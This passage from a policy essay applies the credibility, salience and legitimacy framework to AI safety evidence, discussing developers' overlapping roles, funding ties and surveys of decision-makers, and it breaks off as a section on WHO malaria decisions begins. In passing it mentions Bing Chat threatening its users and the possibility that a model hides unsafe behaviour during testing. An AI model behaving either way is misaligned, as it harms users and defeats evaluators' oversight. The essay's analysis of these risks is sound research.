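# Credibility, salience and legitimacy of AI safety evidence in regulation

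## What the three qualities are, and why AI safety strains them

According to one influential account of how science reaches government, evidence needs credibility, salience and legitimacy before officials will use it. People find evidence credible if they think it is technically sound, salient if it bears on a decision they have to make, and legitimate if they think its producers acted fairly. The account grew out of studies of groundwater, weather forecasts, crop breeding and fisheries. Cash, Clark and colleagues set it out in a working paper for Harvard's Kennedy School of Government, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), and then in a journal article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003).

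Cash and colleagues wanted to explain why scientists produce information that nobody uses while decision-makers go without information they need, even where governments have committed themselves to act. People who worried about this had mostly tried to make the science more believable, which the group thought addressed only one of three problems.

AI safety research, which studies how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it, can go to waste in the same way. It also has a complication that the original cases mostly lacked. Legislators want to regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies also write much of the evidence about their own models, pay for some of the rest, and decide who else may examine the models closely.

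Regulatory use covers any use of evidence by officials or lawmakers in making, applying or enforcing a rule. Suppose a test finds that a new model can spot security flaws in banking software faster than specialists can. A regulator who writes the test's score into a rule, so that models above it need extra safeguards, has used the evidence to make a decision. A legislator who reads the same test and starts to think of AI as a security matter rather than a consumer matter has used it conceptually, even if no bill changes. A minister who settled on the rule months ago for other reasons and quotes the test in a speech has used it to justify that choice. All three might cite the test in the same words, so a citation is weak evidence that a study changed anybody's mind. Conceptual use also fits the idea of salience a little awkwardly, since it can happen years before there is any decision for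 the evidence to inform.

### Judgements by an audience

Cash and colleagues called the three qualities attributions because people attribute them to evidence, and often disagree about whether it has them. Credibility is an audience's judgement that the evidence is scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Salience is the audience's judgement that the evidence is relevant to a decision it has to make and available when it has to decide. Legitimacy is the audience's judgement that the people who produced and used the evidence followed a fair and unbiased process and heard those concerned.

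Evidence is salient only if it covers the timing and scale that matter to the person using it. A farmer who knows how much rain to expect this year, but not when it will fall, still doesn't know when to plant. A correct finding about a continent may not help the manager of one reservoir.

The working paper illustrates the disagreement with a state government and the landowners who pump from an aquifer in that state. State officials find the state geological survey's assessment of the aquifer credible, because the survey employs the best geologists in the state and other scientists have reviewed the work. Landowners don't believe it, because the geologists don't know the conditions on their land. The state's water plan is salient to officials, who need to divide the water across the whole state, but it leaves out what worries people in one county. Officials consider the rules that follow fair,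 and therefore legitimate, because the state owns the water, while landowners consider them unfair because they had no say in them.

An AI safety study could split its readers in the same way. A research team might publish code that gets a chatbot to give dangerous chemistry instructions in 40 out of 100 attempts. An engineer would find the study credible after running the code and watching the safeguards fail. A legislator who can't run the code would have to work out, before finding it credible, whether 40 in 100 is a lot, whether the team picked easy questions, and whether the chatbot's maker, which denies the finding, knows better.

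Most policymakers are in the legislator's position most of the time. Cash and colleagues say that such audiences judge credibility "by proxy", using the process, the participants and the organisation's record. Readers discount results if they think interests, rather than science, determined them. A respected expert lends credibility to work that readers can't assess themselves, and an organisation gains credibility if it has been right before. People are also more likely to find evidence credible, salient or legitimate when others already do. Open disagreement among experts lowers credibility, and opponents of a study's implications have good reason to play it up.

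Credibility can also change over time, as users find out whether the scientists were right. This works well for seasonal forecasts, because farmers can see whether a predicted drought arrives and learn a little more about whom to believe. It works much less well for the gravest claims in AI safety. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, describes the field's central task as producing evidence of absence, which means showing that a system will not do certain things even when somebody pushes it to. A year without a catastrophe could mean that a model was safe, or that it was dangerous and people were lucky. Navaie adds that an advanced model might hide unsafe behaviour during a test, so even a clean result needs explaining. Audiences therefore can't rely much on outcomes to judge these claims, and have to rely more on process, participants and reputation.

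### The threshold claim

The working paper gives two brief examples of evidence falling short on a single quality. The first is the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which the United Nations Environment Programme unveiled in November 1995 for national delegates to the Convention on Biological Diversity. Cash and Clark (2001) report in *From science to policy* that it ran to over 1,000 pages and came from more than 1,500 scientists around the world. It had very strong scientific authority by the usual standards, but the delegates had little interest in the questions the assessors had chosen and largely ignored it.

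The second is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in its early years, a body that some people now propose to copy for AI. Its designers put credibility first, with peer review and careful vetting of participants. Participants from developing countries then objected that the panel had too few scientists from their regions and took too little account of their perspectives. Better climate models would not have answered this objection, because it was about fairness.

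Cash and colleagues conclude from cases like these that evidence influences decisions only if its audiences find it sufficiently credible, salient and legitimate at the same time. Evidence that does very well on two of these qualities can still fail to influence decisions if it falls short on the third.

The invented scores below illustrate the claim with arithmetic. An audience rates two studies on each quality from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent).

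| | Credibility | Salience | Legitimacy | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study A | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3.7 | 1 |
| Study B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |

Study A has a much higher average score than Study B, but Study B has the higher minimum. An audience that requires at least a 2 on every quality will use the mediocre Study B and ignore the excellent Study A. If it requires at least a 4, it will use neither. The rule matters most to the team behind Study A, whose natural response to being ignored is to do more science. That might help a little if the audience averages the scores, but if it applies a threshold, only work on legitimacy will help.

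The rule becomes stricter when more than one audience has to agree. Study B might score 3, 3 and 3 with a ministry but 3, 3 and 1 with the legislature that has to pass the ministry's bill. Its lowest score across both audiences is then 1, so it is no better off than Study A.

The claim is hard to test because Cash and colleagues say that thresholds exist but not where they lie, and they allow them to differ between issues and change over time. An analyst who starts from evidence that went unused can nearly always find some quality that somebody thought deficient and conclude that it fell below the threshold. To test the claim, one would have to measure the qualities separately from the outcome, which a few surveys of decision-makers have tried to do. Cash and colleagues also hedge more in the working paper than later summaries of it tend to. They say that evidence from an unfair process has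 a high probability of going unused, which leaves room for exceptions.

### How raising one quality moves the others

A researcher who accepts the threshold claim may struggle to raise all three qualities together, because they interfere with each other. The working paper describes how each pair conflicts, and all of these conflicts arise in AI policy.

The obvious way to make a study more salient is to involve the people who will use it, so that they can say what they need to know. Involving them can lower credibility, because outsiders may suspect that politics has tainted the science. It can also lower legitimacy, because some participants may think that others should not be involved. For example, a safety-testing standard written with developers will probably fit the way models are built, but some critics will reject it because developers helped write it.

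Efforts to raise credibility have the opposite problem. Scientists protect their work from suspicion by keeping their distance from the people who could have told them what the decision was about, which makes the study more believable but less useful. This distance also reduces legitimacy, because a process that admits only recognised experts shuts out sceptics, people with unorthodox training, and people who live with the problem.

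Efforts to increase legitimacy can weaken salience and credibility. Giving everyone concerned a hearing may change the question, and the new question, even if it is better, can be of no use to an official who needed the old one answered by a deadline. An open process, like one that involves officials, can also look political to anyone who thinks science should be insulated from politics.

Crop breeding shows several of these problems together. In conventional programmes, breeders hesitated to work with farmers because they could not then have standardised their trials, and they feared for their credibility. Their laboratory and greenhouse work kept its scientific standing, but the resulting crops often didn't suit local conditions or farming methods, and lacked the taste or storage life that farmers wanted. Nobody had consulted the farmers, who saw little reason to think the process fair.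 When Cash and colleagues wrote, the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center was working with farmers to avoid these problems and trying several ways of dividing the work between them and its scientists. It was too early to say how well these arrangements worked.

Each of these interactions can also be positive, with efforts to improve one quality improving another. Users who join a study to make it relevant bring local knowledge, which can make it more accurate and therefore more credible. People are also more likely to think a process fair if they have taken part in it and can see how it works. When a team adds disciplines to strengthen its science, the new members ask different questions, some of which matter to decision-makers. Adding experts whom earlier studies left out increases legitimacy as well as expertise. Widening participation for the sake of fairness may involve decision-makers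 more closely in choosing the questions and add knowledge that the specialists lacked.

So inviting officials to help design a study can raise or lower its credibility. People can use the theory to identify what to watch for, but not to predict which effect will occur. Cash and colleagues admit that they have no formula, but one approach they describe is to address the qualities in sequence. The United States' national assessment of climate change first gathered regional groups of citizens and officials to settle the questions, for salience and legitimacy, and then gave more selective work to experts, for credibility.

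### Boundary organisations

Another approach is to give the job to a boundary organisation, a body that answers to both researchers and policymakers and carries questions and findings between them. The best-described example in the working paper is a modest one from southwest Nebraska, where farmers and ranchers have been pumping down the High Plains Aquifer.

A water management district there has worked since the 1970s with the county extension agent, a local adviser attached to the state university, to build computer models of the aquifer. Farmers and water managers ask what would happen to the water level if the district capped pumping, or if farmers switched from corn to wheat. Scientists from the US Geological Survey do the modelling and submit it to peer review. University researchers add the economics and agronomy, and the district's technicians measure the wells. The district's manager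 and the extension agent go between these groups, explaining each to the others and settling who does what.

The two go-betweens can do this partly because each side can punish them for favoring the other. A locally elected board hires and fires the district's manager, who must also follow regulations that state agencies and courts enforce. The extension agent answers to a local board and a university department. Both go-betweens also keep the boundary only partly open, letting farmers choose which questions the model should answer but not what the answers are.

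Comparing cases strengthens the argument somewhat. By the late 1990s, several water districts in Texas saw that they needed to limit pumping, but they had no close ties to university researchers, federal scientists or state managers. They therefore had no models to persuade their constituents or to tell which limits would work. In the Pacific, a centre that combined federal agencies, universities and local water managers turned El Niño forecasts into advice about particular streams and sides of islands. No organisation played the same role in southern Africa, where farmers often got forecasts late or couldn't interpret them. A New York institute tried to fill part of the gap but struggled as an outsider. These are only a few cases, and the places also differ in other ways. Cash and colleagues present their list of helpful arrangements as hypotheses.

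### Who holds which role in AI safety

The working paper introduces its ideas with a deliberately simple picture in which one scientist has knowledge, one decision-maker needs it, and an institutional boundary lies between them. Credibility starts to matter once the picture includes a second scientist who disagrees with the first, and legitimacy once it includes a second decision-maker with other concerns. The scientists and decision-makers are different people at every stage.

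In AI safety, the producers and users of evidence are frequently the same people, or have the same employer. Producer and user overlap means that the same people or organisations do more than one of the following: produce evidence, are regulated by it, pay for it or decide on it. A frontier developer can hold six positions at once.

AI companies also do research themselves. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta all ranked among the top 20 organisations by papers accepted at the 2023 NeurIPS conference, one of the main annual meetings in machine learning. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), which covers research on large general-purpose models, credits 4,851 papers to 611 academic institutions and 1,425 to 163 companies and other industry bodies, a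 little over a fifth of the total. Google and Microsoft published more than any single university.

A fifth is much less than talk of corporate domination would suggest, but industry's share of the models themselves is far larger. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites the AI Index, an annual statistical survey, for the figure that industry produced 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024. It also notes that in 2021 the US federal government put $1.5 billion into academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, published in Transformer, which covers AI policy, notes that less than a decade ago a language model could be trained on a handful of graphics chips, which a university could afford. Academics can still write most of the papers, but much of what regulators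 want to know about the newest models can only be learned with access to those models, which the developers hold.

Developers also study different things than other researchers might. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority* reports that corporate research focuses more on pre-release work, such as alignment (getting a model to act as its makers intend) and testing, than on problems that appear after release, such as bias. This makes the research more salient to officials who decide whether a model may go on sale, but does little for those who handle complaints about models already in use.

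The developer is also the regulated party, so it has an interest in what the evidence shows. Casper and colleagues compare AI with tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, where companies facing regulation promoted doubtful science and then called for more research before anybody acted. The comparison establishes a motive and a precedent, but not that any particular AI study is biased. They also complain, more specifically, about evidence that is never published. In early 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that sometimes turned hostile and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the product but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on what had gone wrong, although other researchers could have learned a lot from one. Credibility, salience and legitimacy describe how an audience receives evidence that exists, but a company that produces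 the evidence and is subject to the rule can also influence what evidence is available, by choosing what to write down and what to release.

The developer also uses its own tests. Before it releases a model, it tests the model for dangerous abilities, decides whether the safeguards are good enough, and publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Developer evidence, meaning tests, reports and research on a system by the company that built it, therefore has its first audience inside the company. The developer can make this evidence salient to that audience with little effort, because the people who run the tests work with the people making the decision and know what it is and when it is due. A legislature that later relies on the same system card is using a document written for a different decision.

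Big technology companies pay for other people's research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that 61 percent of papers at leading AI conferences report some funder, and that big technology companies funded about 10 percent of all papers, or roughly one in six of those with a funder. The industry-funded share fell from 11 percent in 2020 to 9 percent in 2022. These figures may understate the connection, because a professor with no company grant on this year's paper may have had one on the last, or may want one for the next. Casper and colleagues cite an earlier study by Abdalla and Abdalla, which covered whole careers instead of single papers and found that a large majority of academic computer scientists had at some time taken money or a job from a big technology company.

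Disclosure lets readers allow for this, but it does not always happen. Casper and colleagues examined a 2024 article that called for "evidence-based" AI policy and found that five of its seventeen authors, including a vice-president at Meta and founders of several AI firms, had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. A note later added to the article said that several authors had unlisted affiliations and wrote in a personal capacity, but it did not name the affiliations. A legislator who judged the article by who wrote it would have seen a list of academics.

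The two remaining positions are harder to count. A developer is host to outside assessors, the private or governmental people and bodies that examine its systems or conduct. They need access that the developer can grant, limit or withdraw. A developer is also a former employer of officials. A government that wants staff who can read a system card critically has to find people who have worked with the kind of model it describes. Transformer describes how access to the models draws researchers into the companies, where staff vet what the researchers publish. Many of the people a government would most like to hire will have worked under those conditions. They bring knowledge that the civil service lacks, but also ties to old colleagues and perhaps old loyalties, which an outsider cannot easily measure.

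Philanthropic funders also combine roles, paying both for safety research and for policy organisations that take the research to legislators. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe the Future Fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In 2022 the fund put large sums into organisations, research and media concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, and it dissolved when the exchange went bankrupt. In a podcast interview about the study, Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said that the field had built its own non-profits, think tanks and polling organisations. On her account, a funder with a view about AI can support a study, a survey showing public concern about its subject, and the group that presents both to a minister. She added that older institutions have always worked this way.

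The roles of evidence producer and regulator also overlap when government institutes test AI models, because the institutes produce evidence for the same government that writes the rules. That should make their findings salient, but a company affected by them might reasonably ask whether the institute wanted a particular result.

None of these counts gives industry's share of safety research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers* tracks funding across all AI research, and *The Role of Computing Resources* tracks authors across all work on foundation models. The best recent count of safety papers, in *Whose Safety?* (2026), doesn't divide them by employer or funder. *Whose Safety?* classified papers accepted at major machine-learning and ethics conferences and found 34 safety papers in 2020, or 0.5 percent of the total, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 percent. Growth accelerated between 2023 and 2024, when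 the count rose from 160 to 580. The funding figures end in 2022, before nearly all of this growth, so applying the 10 percent to safety research today would be a guess.

*Whose Safety?* also bears on legitimacy. Over 97 percent of the safety papers appeared at mainstream venues and only 63 at the three conferences devoted to ethics. At the four machine-learning conferences that publish most safety research, 30 of the 3,307 papers on safety or ethics were about racial harm. Someone who thinks racial harm is the first thing to ask about an AI system could accept every result in that literature and still object that researchers had neglected the question.

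### Trust, reputation and the fairness of the process

Ahmed and colleagues studied how people in AI safety form their beliefs, looking at web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They conclude that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism (a movement to do the most good with one's money and career) and in threats to human survival have merged into one community, with shared values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. Its members work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations. Navaie concludes from the study that the field relies heavily on trust and reputation. In the podcast interview, Ahmed described people posting research to forums without peer review and building quickly on one another's posts because they thought the matter was urgent.

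Ahmed is a critic of the field, which has changed since her team began its research in 2022. The papers that *Whose Safety?* counted had all been accepted at conferences, so a good deal of safety work now also goes through ordinary academic channels. However, Navaie coded a pilot sample of ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their own limitations properly. With ten papers and one coder the estimate is rough, but even the top of the 95 percent confidence interval, which runs from 0 to about 28 percent, would make independent checking uncommon.

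Cash and colleagues describe trust and reputation as proxies, and every audience uses them. Their value depends on their coming from more than one source. A legislator can ask who ran the process, who took part, and which organisation has a good record, but for evidence about a frontier model the answer to all three may be the developer. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a policy manager at a non-profit research organisation said people assume that AI companies have the best scientists and so must know what they are talking about, although the companies have a commercial reason to make their models look robust. Other interviewees doubted the rigour and neutrality of industry research but still valued companies' talent and their data from real use. A reputation earned in one community also may not carry over to another. One of these interviewees said the safety community has its own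 prejudice against traditional academia.

Overlap also makes it harder to tell doubts about credibility from doubts about legitimacy, as when a reader distrusts a system card because the company wrote it. Cash and colleagues put the suspicion that interests settled the results under credibility and bias in the process under legitimacy, but here the two suspicions are nearly the same. One way to separate them is to imagine that an outsider with full access repeats the test and gets the same result. If that satisfies the reader, the doubt was about credibility, but a reader who still objects, because the company chose which dangers to test for and which results to publish, or because nobody heard from the people the model might harm, is objecting to the card's legitimacy.

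The original research contains one case with a good deal of overlap, the fisheries. Before the northern cod stocks collapsed off Newfoundland and Labrador, government scientists estimated the number of fish partly from catch rates supplied by the offshore fleet, which was part of the regulated industry. Inshore fishermen were catching fewer and fewer fish, which contradicted the offshore fleet's claims of a healthy stock, but the assessment had no comparable way to take inshore catches into account. The scientific advisory committee was also embedded in the fisheries department, and inshore fishermen thought it shared the department's politics.

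Cash and colleagues generalise from the fisheries they studied that the closer managers' ties to the scientists who advise them, the more salient, credible and legitimate they find the advice. Those ties can make the advice look worse on all three counts to outsiders who think the managing organisation is politicised. This suggests that AI developers, and officials who work alongside them, will rate the developers' evidence highest on these qualities, and that people outside both groups will rate it lowest. Those outsiders include many legislators and most of the public they answer to. The officials closest to the evidence may also find it hard to notice how outsiders see it.

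The Canadian department responded by opening its assessments to more stakeholders and making the process easier to follow. Preliminary interviews suggested that the assessments' legitimacy and credibility improved. The department could make these changes because it controlled the assessments, but the tests behind a system card belong to the developer, so a government that wants to open them up has to persuade or compel the company.

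## Do the three qualities predict use? Surveys of decision-makers

Some people who advise governments treat the threshold claim as settled. In *Under what conditions is science considered relevant and authoritative in policymaking?*, a British Academy report written after the Covid-19 pandemic began, Oliver and Pearce state that perceived salience, credibility and legitimacy determine whether anyone uses a piece of evidence. They cite the 2003 article by Cash and colleagues, which drew on case studies. Two studies of environmental policy come closer to testing the claim, though only one looked at whether highly rated evidence had more effect. The other looked at what makes decision-makers rate evidence highly.

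### Fourteen Dutch experiments

McFadgen and Huitema (2017), in *Experimentation at the interface of science and policy*, asked whether the way people organise a policy experiment changes what decision-makers think of it. They define a policy experiment as a temporary, controlled field trial of a new idea that produces evidence for later decisions. They found that 18 of 147 pilot projects in the Dutch environment sector met this definition and dealt with adapting to climate change. In one of these, De Kerf (1997 to 2003), the organisers cut through the front dunes on the coast of North Holland to test whether natural processes could restore the dunes without making the coast less safe. Budget cuts stopped the monitoring, but the Dutch government later adopted the approach in its coastal policy.

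McFadgen and Huitema analysed 14 of the 18 experiments and sorted them into three designs. In a technocratic experiment, experts work apart from policymakers and hand over the results at the end. In a boundary experiment, officials work with people outside government, who can choose to join and whose practical and local knowledge counts alongside the scientists'. Policymakers usually run an advocacy experiment to build support for a solution they have already chosen, so they admit people who agree with them and keep others out.

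They derived a prediction for each design from the earlier literature, including the work of Cash and colleagues. Technocratic experiments would seem highly credible because independent scientists ran them, and moderately legitimate because their reporting was open but their membership was closed. They would not seem salient, because the experts had no contact with the people who needed the answer. Boundary experiments would gain legitimacy from open membership but lose some credibility by mixing science with other kinds of knowledge. Advocacy experiments would seem salient, because policymakers chose the question and timed the results, but not very credible or legitimate.

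In October and November 2014, 510 council members and heads of policy departments in the places where the experiments had run received a survey by email. The survey had seven questions about credibility, nine about salience and five about legitimacy, each answered on a scale from 1 to 5. Respondents said, for example, whether they trusted the experts, whether the evidence had created a chance to renew policy, and whether the experiment had included everyone relevant in the area. Of the 164 people who replied, 96 had heard of the experiment in their area, and 74 answered enough questions to be included.

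The table shows the average scores, with the predictions in brackets. A score of 4 or more counted as high, 3 or less as low, and anything in between as medium.

| Design | Experiments | Respondents | Credibility | Salience | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technocratic | 5 | 24 | 3.9 (high) | 3.3 (low) | 3.5 (medium) |
| Boundary | 3 | 15 | 4.5 (medium) | 3.7 (medium) | 4.3 (high) |
| Advocacy | 6 | 35 | 4.2 (low) | 3.8 (high) | 3.9 (low) |
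| All | 14 | 74 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.8 |

Three of the nine predictions were correct. McFadgen and Huitema at one point predicted medium to high salience for advocacy experiments, and by that version 3.8 would count as a fourth success, but they used the stricter version to assess their results.

The technocratic experiments scored lowest on all three qualities. Their credibility score of 3.9 was still respectable, but it was significantly lower than the score for boundary experiments. Respondents had less confidence in the experts who ran technocratic experiments, found the experiments' questions less clear, and thought those questions more likely to lose relevance over time. Cash and colleagues had warned that scientists who keep their distance gain credibility but lose salience and legitimacy. In these experiments, distance seems to have reduced credibility too. McFadgen and Huitema infer that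 practical, local knowledge makes evidence more believable to decision-makers than scientific knowledge alone.

This finding concerns distance from policymakers and residents, not from a regulated company, so an AI developer couldn't cite it to argue that working closely with the developer makes outside assessors more believable. It does suggest that an assessor who wants legislators' trust should talk to some of them before finishing the report.

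The advocacy experiments are harder to interpret because they scored 3.9 for legitimacy even though their design keeps critics out. McFadgen and Huitema tentatively explain this by saying that all six took place where nobody objected much, so there were no critics to exclude. They add that a decision-maker would learn that people felt left out only if those people protested. If so, officials' ratings of legitimacy partly measure whether anyone has complained to them yet, and could fall quickly once somebody does.

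Design also explains less of the variation in scores than the averages suggest. McFadgen and Huitema conclude that it accounts for most differences in the scores, which is too strong if it means differences between respondents. The squared distances of the credibility scores from their average add up to 28.0, of which 2.97, or 11 percent, lies between the designs. The share is 15 percent for salience and 14 percent for legitimacy. Most of the variation was therefore among people who rated experiments of the same design. The boundary scores also come from 15 people and three experiments, so one well-liked project could have raised them noticeably.

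The gaps in the responses also matter. Water authorities supplied 42 percent of the replies, perhaps because the president of their association had endorsed the survey, and only four replies came from the national ministry. Another 68 people replied but had never heard of the experiment in their area, although the researchers had given priority to councillors with environmental responsibilities. These people could not judge evidence they had not heard of, so the survey has no scores from them.

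The scores also cannot show whether the three qualities lead to use, because McFadgen and Huitema counted favourable impressions as influence and did not check whether those impressions affected decisions. They cite an earlier comparison of five American social experiments, in which Greenberg and colleagues found no sign that the results had decided whether officials adopted a policy, because political reasons took priority.

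### Raters who started or paid for the experiment

McFadgen and Huitema also asked what part each respondent's organisation had played in the experiment. Respondents whose organisation had initiated an experiment rated it significantly higher on all three qualities, and those whose organisation had funded one rated it as more credible. Ratings did not differ significantly among respondents whose organisation had taken part only as a stakeholder or had supplied knowledge, so involvement alone doesn't seem to explain the higher ratings.

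There are innocent explanations for the initiators' higher ratings. An organisation that starts an experiment picks a question it wants answered, so the results really are more relevant to it. Its staff may also know the work better than others do. The higher legitimacy ratings are harder to explain this way, because the initiators were judging the fairness of a process they had set up themselves.

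The initiator effect may also explain part of the apparent penalty for isolating experts. Policymakers generally organise advocacy experiments and help to start boundary experiments, but technocratic experiments keep them at a distance. Fewer of the decision-makers who rated technocratic experiments would therefore have worked for an initiator, which would lower the scores even if respondents did not care about the design. McFadgen and Huitema tested design and role separately, so their results can't rule this out.

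The Dutch respondents were public officials, so extending the result to companies is a guess. The result fits what Cash and colleagues saw in fisheries, where managers with close ties to their scientists thought better of the advice. If initiating and funding research also raises ratings of it at a frontier developer, the developer's managers will find its own safety tests more convincing than outsiders do, even if everyone acts in good faith. The same could happen at a ministry that sets up its own testing institute.

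### Legitimacy and impact in fifteen conservation projects

*Policy impacts of ecosystem services knowledge* (Posner, McKenzie and Ricketts, 2016) measured the effect on policy of knowledge about ecosystem services, the benefits people receive from nature, such as clean water or protection from storms. A University of Vermont news article, *Why does some research lead to changes in public policy*, describes it as the first quantitative analysis of how environmental knowledge affects the attitudes and decisions of conservation policymakers.

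The researchers studied 15 cases from around the world in which scientists had used the same software, InVEST, to inform environmental planning. The results included new coastal preservation laws and better protection for species, but some cases had much more impact than others. To measure the difference, the researchers combined expert reviews of the cases with surveys of decision-makers. They recorded how the scientists had engaged with people, through emails, phone calls and meetings, and how decision-makers perceived the resulting knowledge. They then tested which of these factors were associated with impact, which they measured in several ways.

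Legitimacy was associated with impact more often than credibility or salience was. Posner and colleagues call it "of paramount importance", and they were surprised to find that credibility did not significantly predict impact. Their explanation is that when scientists met landowners, businesses and conservation groups, decision-makers were more likely to see the resulting knowledge as unbiased and as representing several points of view, and so were readier to consider it. They therefore advise scientists to consult widely and universities to give scientists time and incentives to do so.

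Credibility may seem to matter little only because of how the researchers chose their cases. Every project used the same standard tool, so technical quality probably varied much less than it would among studies picked at random. Suppose an audience requires at least a 3 out of 5 on each quality, and every project scores 4 or 5 for credibility but anything from 1 to 5 for legitimacy. Credibility will then not predict use, because every project has enough of it, and legitimacy will seem to be all that matters. This would follow from the threshold claim, but the result would not carry over to a field like AI safety, where people still argue about whether the tests measure what they are supposed to.

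Fifteen cases are also very few. With one data point per case, a correlation has to exceed about 0.51 to be significant at the 5 percent level. If the true correlation between credibility and impact were 0.4, which would matter a good deal in practice, a study of this size would miss it about two times in three. Even if one predictor is significant and another isn't, the difference between them may be due to chance.

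All 15 cases came from the Natural Capital Project, a research partnership to which McKenzie, one of the three researchers, belonged. Membership presumably helped the team reach decision-makers and understand what had happened in each case. But it also means the best evidence that looking unbiased matters comes partly from people assessing their own organisation's work.

### Use as a cause of the ratings

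A correlation between legitimacy and impact would also appear if a study's impact affected how legitimate people later said it was. Suppose a coastal council bans building near the shore after reading a study of storm damage, and a researcher later asks the councillors whether the study was fair. They have defended the ban in public, and calling the study biased would undermine their decision, so they say it was fair. Councillors in the next town, who rejected a similar ban, have a reason to call the study unfair. A researcher who surveyed many such councils would find that studies rated as legitimate had more impact, even if no councillor thought about legitimacy before voting.

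Officials may also remember both an inclusive process and a large impact because their agency wanted the law from the start. An agency that already wants to protect its coast will probably make time for the scientists, invite local groups to the meetings, and then pass the law.

There is some reason to take these possibilities seriously. *Understanding the use of ecosystem service knowledge in decision making* (McKenzie, Posner and Tillmann, 2014) describes people using knowledge strategically, to justify views they already held. *Institutional challenges in putting ecosystem service knowledge* (2017) covers 22 cases of land and water management in Europe and Latin America. Knowledge was not used to decide impartially between policy options in any of them, although most showed some learning. If evidence rarely settles a choice, some of what counts as impact must be people citing studies they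 already agreed with, and those people can be expected to call the studies fair. The Dutch initiators, who had committed to an experiment before seeing any results, rated it higher on everything.

Posner's results may be only weak evidence against the possibility that people simply approved of whatever they had used. If they had, credibility ratings should have tracked impact, as legitimacy ratings did, but they didn't. However, every project used the same software, so credibility may have varied too little for a link to appear.

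Researchers could collect officials' ratings when a study arrives and then record how the officials use it, if at all. They could also give different officials the same findings but name different producers, which would test the producer's effect directly. For AI, they might attribute one set of test results to the developer for some readers and to a university for others. Neither survey used a design like these, so the direction of the effect remains unclear.

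### Disputes over the terms

Even a better-timed survey can be unclear, because the three terms are vague. Heink, Marquard and colleagues (2015), in *Conceptualizing credibility, relevance and legitimacy for evaluating the effectiveness of science–policy interfaces*, describe them as hazy and find that they have a variety of meanings. Many writers in this literature say "relevance" for salience. Two evaluators who use the terms as criteria can therefore score the same project differently without disagreeing about any fact.

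The Dutch survey shows how the meaning of credibility can change. Cash and colleagues defined it by scientific standards, but McFadgen and Huitema note that later writers widened it to include knowledge of particular places. Adding residents' observations to the measurements reduces a study's credibility under the narrower definition but can increase it under the wider one. Part of the surprise about boundary experiments may therefore come from comparing predictions based on the old definition with judgements based on the new one. This probably doesn't explain all of it, because the survey also asked about data quality and trust in the experts, which belong under either definition.

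Bias is harder to classify, because it could fall under either credibility or legitimacy. Posner's doctoral dissertation, *The impact of ecosystem services knowledge on decisions* (2015), describes legitimate knowledge as unbiased and representative of many viewpoints. A decision-maker who thought a sponsor had slanted a study's findings would presumably rate the study lower on legitimacy under Posner's definition, and lower on credibility under Cash and colleagues'. If respondents recorded most of their distrust under legitimacy, that would make legitimacy a better predictor of impact and credibility a worse one.

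Other researchers have kept the three terms but doubt that they are enough. In *Assessing the impact of transdisciplinary research*, Hansson and Polk (2018) tried to use them to connect the quality of a research process with its later effects. They found the terms useful for discussing projects but inadequate for evaluating impact. In *Adding ‘iterativity’ to the credibility, relevance, legitimacy*, Sarkki, Tinch and colleagues (2015) added a fourth quality, iterativity, to capture how exchanges between scientists and policymakers develop over time. A one-off survey can't measure that development because it records opinions at a single moment.

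Dunn and Laing (2017) conducted more than seventy interviews with policymakers in the urban water sector. In *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)*, they argued that the three qualities mostly reflect scientists' perspective, and proposed replacing them with applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility. Applicability and timing are already part of salience as Cash and colleagues define it, so the proposal largely splits salience into parts and drops credibility and legitimacy.

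Tangney (2017), in *What use is CRELE?*, replied in the same journal that Dunn and Laing had used the terms with some of the usual ambiguities and had not addressed other ambiguities in the terms themselves. He also argued that interviews like theirs should not alone determine a framework's worth, and that the replacement would have its own dangers. He accepted that the three qualities are flawed but thought they point to the right priorities for using evidence in public decisions.

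Tangney's doubts about the interviews are reasonable. Officials may not know what persuades them, and an official who says she wants a short report on time may still reject one from a source she distrusts. A system card that reached a regulator on schedule, in plain language, and covered exactly the model in question would do well on at least three of Dunn and Laing's criteria, even if nobody outside the company had checked it. But his defence also changes the theory's purpose. If officials care mainly about timing and convenience, the three qualities might still describe the evidence that officials ought to use, but they would no longer explain what officials do, which is what Cash and colleagues meant them to do.

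Cash and Belloy (2020) returned to the model in *Salience, Credibility and Legitimacy in a Rapidly Shifting World*, asking how useful it remained under four newer pressures: problems that cross geographical scales, demands for equity, rapid change in digital technology, and a "post-truth world". They emphasised co-production more than a simple checklist would. In co-production, researchers and the people who need the knowledge create it together. Posner's findings about engagement and the boundary experiments' scores both support this approach. Co-production may be harder to defend when the people who need the knowledge include the company it could be used to restrict. Cash and Belloy do not list this overlap between producers and users among their four pressures.

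## Two malaria treatments at the World Health Organization

Unlike the two surveys, *When "Good Evidence" Is Not Enough* (D'Souza and Parkhurst, 2018) follows decisions from start to finish. It traces two decisions at the malaria programme of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency that advises governments on health. Each was about a way of giving malaria drugs to children who might not be ill. WHO eventually recommended both, but participants remember one process as contentious and the other as an example to follow.

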